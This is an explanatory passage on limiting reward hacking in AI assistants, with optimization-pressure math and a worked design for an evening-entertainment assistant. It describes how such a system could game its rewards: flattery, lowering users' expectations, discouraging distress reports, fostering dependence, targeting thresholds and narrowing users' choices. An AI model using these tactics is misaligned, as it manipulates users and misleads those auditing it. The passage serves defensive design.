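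### Limits on pressure and on means

A combination with shared loopholes can still be useful if the system doesn't push it too far. When developers train a chatbot with a penalty λ for moving away from its original behaviour, Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the ideal result multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to

e^(score / λ)

Relaxing the penalty by lowering λ quickly increases the effect of errors. If the measure overrates an answer by one point, the error makes that answer 2.7 times as likely, relative to others, when λ is 1, and 148 times as likely when λ is 0.2.

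Another way to limit pressure is to let the system generate a fixed number of candidates and pick the best. Eisenstein and colleagues give an upper limit on how far this moves its behaviour, measured by KL divergence:

log n − (n − 1)/n

The limit is 1.84 for the best of 16 candidates and 8.21 for the best of 10,000. It no longer holds if developers also train the system to generate higher-scoring candidates.

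The right amount of optimization pressure depends on the harm it causes. In the single-measure budget model where displacement grows as 0.05W², the user's true value peaks at an effort of about 3.9 and falls below zero beyond about 15.6. Designers of real systems don't have that formula, so they need to watch an audited measure and stop optimizing when it no longer improves. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists early stopping among the standard remedies, along with reshaping the reward so that extreme scores earn less.

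A cap on a reward has to be low enough for the model to reach. Sahoo and Shenk capped the reward for length at about 308 words, which was more than the model could fit into its limit.

Restricting what the system can do can work better than adding measures. In the two-measure example, if the designers limit the system to 2 units of the easier loophole, liking rises from 0.65 to 1.57 under the average and from 1.04 to 1.97 under the minimum. The minimum benefits slightly more because once the first measure can rise only through liking, the system gains nothing by inflating the second. One measure that is hard to game can therefore protect the others, provided that they don't all share a loophole.

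### A worked specification

The following design is for an assistant that suggests films, music and conversation in the evenings. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the numbers are only starting points.

1. **Options.** Each Sunday, users say what they would like more of and how long they want to spend. The assistant chooses only among those options and stays within that time.
2. **Reward.** The assistant maximizes the lower of two scores, enjoyment reported at random moments and a rating given the next afternoon. A separate program decides when to ask. Designers express both scores relative to those of a random group that uses the original version, so that a more generous scale does not distort the minimum.
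3. **Thresholds.** The company releases a new version only if users' sleep and time with other people are no worse than in the comparison group, within a margin it has published in advance.
4. **Veto.** If a user reports distress, the assistant stops what it is doing and offers help from a person. Staff review the cause and can prohibit the behaviour. The assistant earns nothing for a low number of reports, since that would reward it for discouraging them.
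5. **Prohibited means.** The assistant may not use guilt, delay a goodbye, send unrequested notifications, disparage a user's other plans or friends, or control anything that acts on the body or brain.
6. **Pressure.** It picks from at most 16 candidates. The company retrains it no more than four times a year, and goes back to the previous version if audited enjoyment has fallen.
7. **Audit.** Outside researchers interview a random sample of users with questions the company has not seen. They also ask a random group to go without the assistant for two weeks, and ask both users and non-users to rate the same set of film clips every few months.

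The two rewarded scores have some separate loopholes. For example, a pleasant ending raises the next day's rating more than it raises ratings at random moments. But both scores are self-reports, so flattery and lowered expectations could raise them together. The design therefore relies heavily on prohibiting certain means and on the audit. The film clips test for changed expectations, because the clips stay the same, and the two-week break tests for dependence. Designers can also give randomly assigned groups copies of the AI saved at different stages of training, as in the procedure for detecting separation.

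The audit needs enough people to detect small falls. With 400 in each group, the standard error of a difference is about 0.07 standard deviations, so the researchers would probably notice a fall of 0.2 but could easily miss one of 0.05.

| Sign of failure | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Both rewarded scores rise but enjoyment in the interviews does not | A shared loophole | Return to the last version where they agreed, and look for actions that became more common |
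| Users rate the unchanged film clips more highly over time, but non-users do not | Lower expectations, or a new way of using the scale | Stop training on ratings and examine what the assistant tells people about their lives |
| During the break, long-term users feel worse than they did before they joined | Dependence | Shorten sessions and help users return to other activities |
| Reports of distress fall but the interviews find as much as before | The assistant discourages reports | Move the reporting button outside the assistant |
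| Sleep settles just inside the permitted margin, version after version | The threshold has become a target | Tighten the margin and measure sleep in a new way |
| The same score is almost always the lower one | A faulty or badly scaled measure | Recalibrate it before training continues |
| Users ask for a narrower range of things each month | The assistant is shaping the advance choices | Offer a random group options from outside their usual list |
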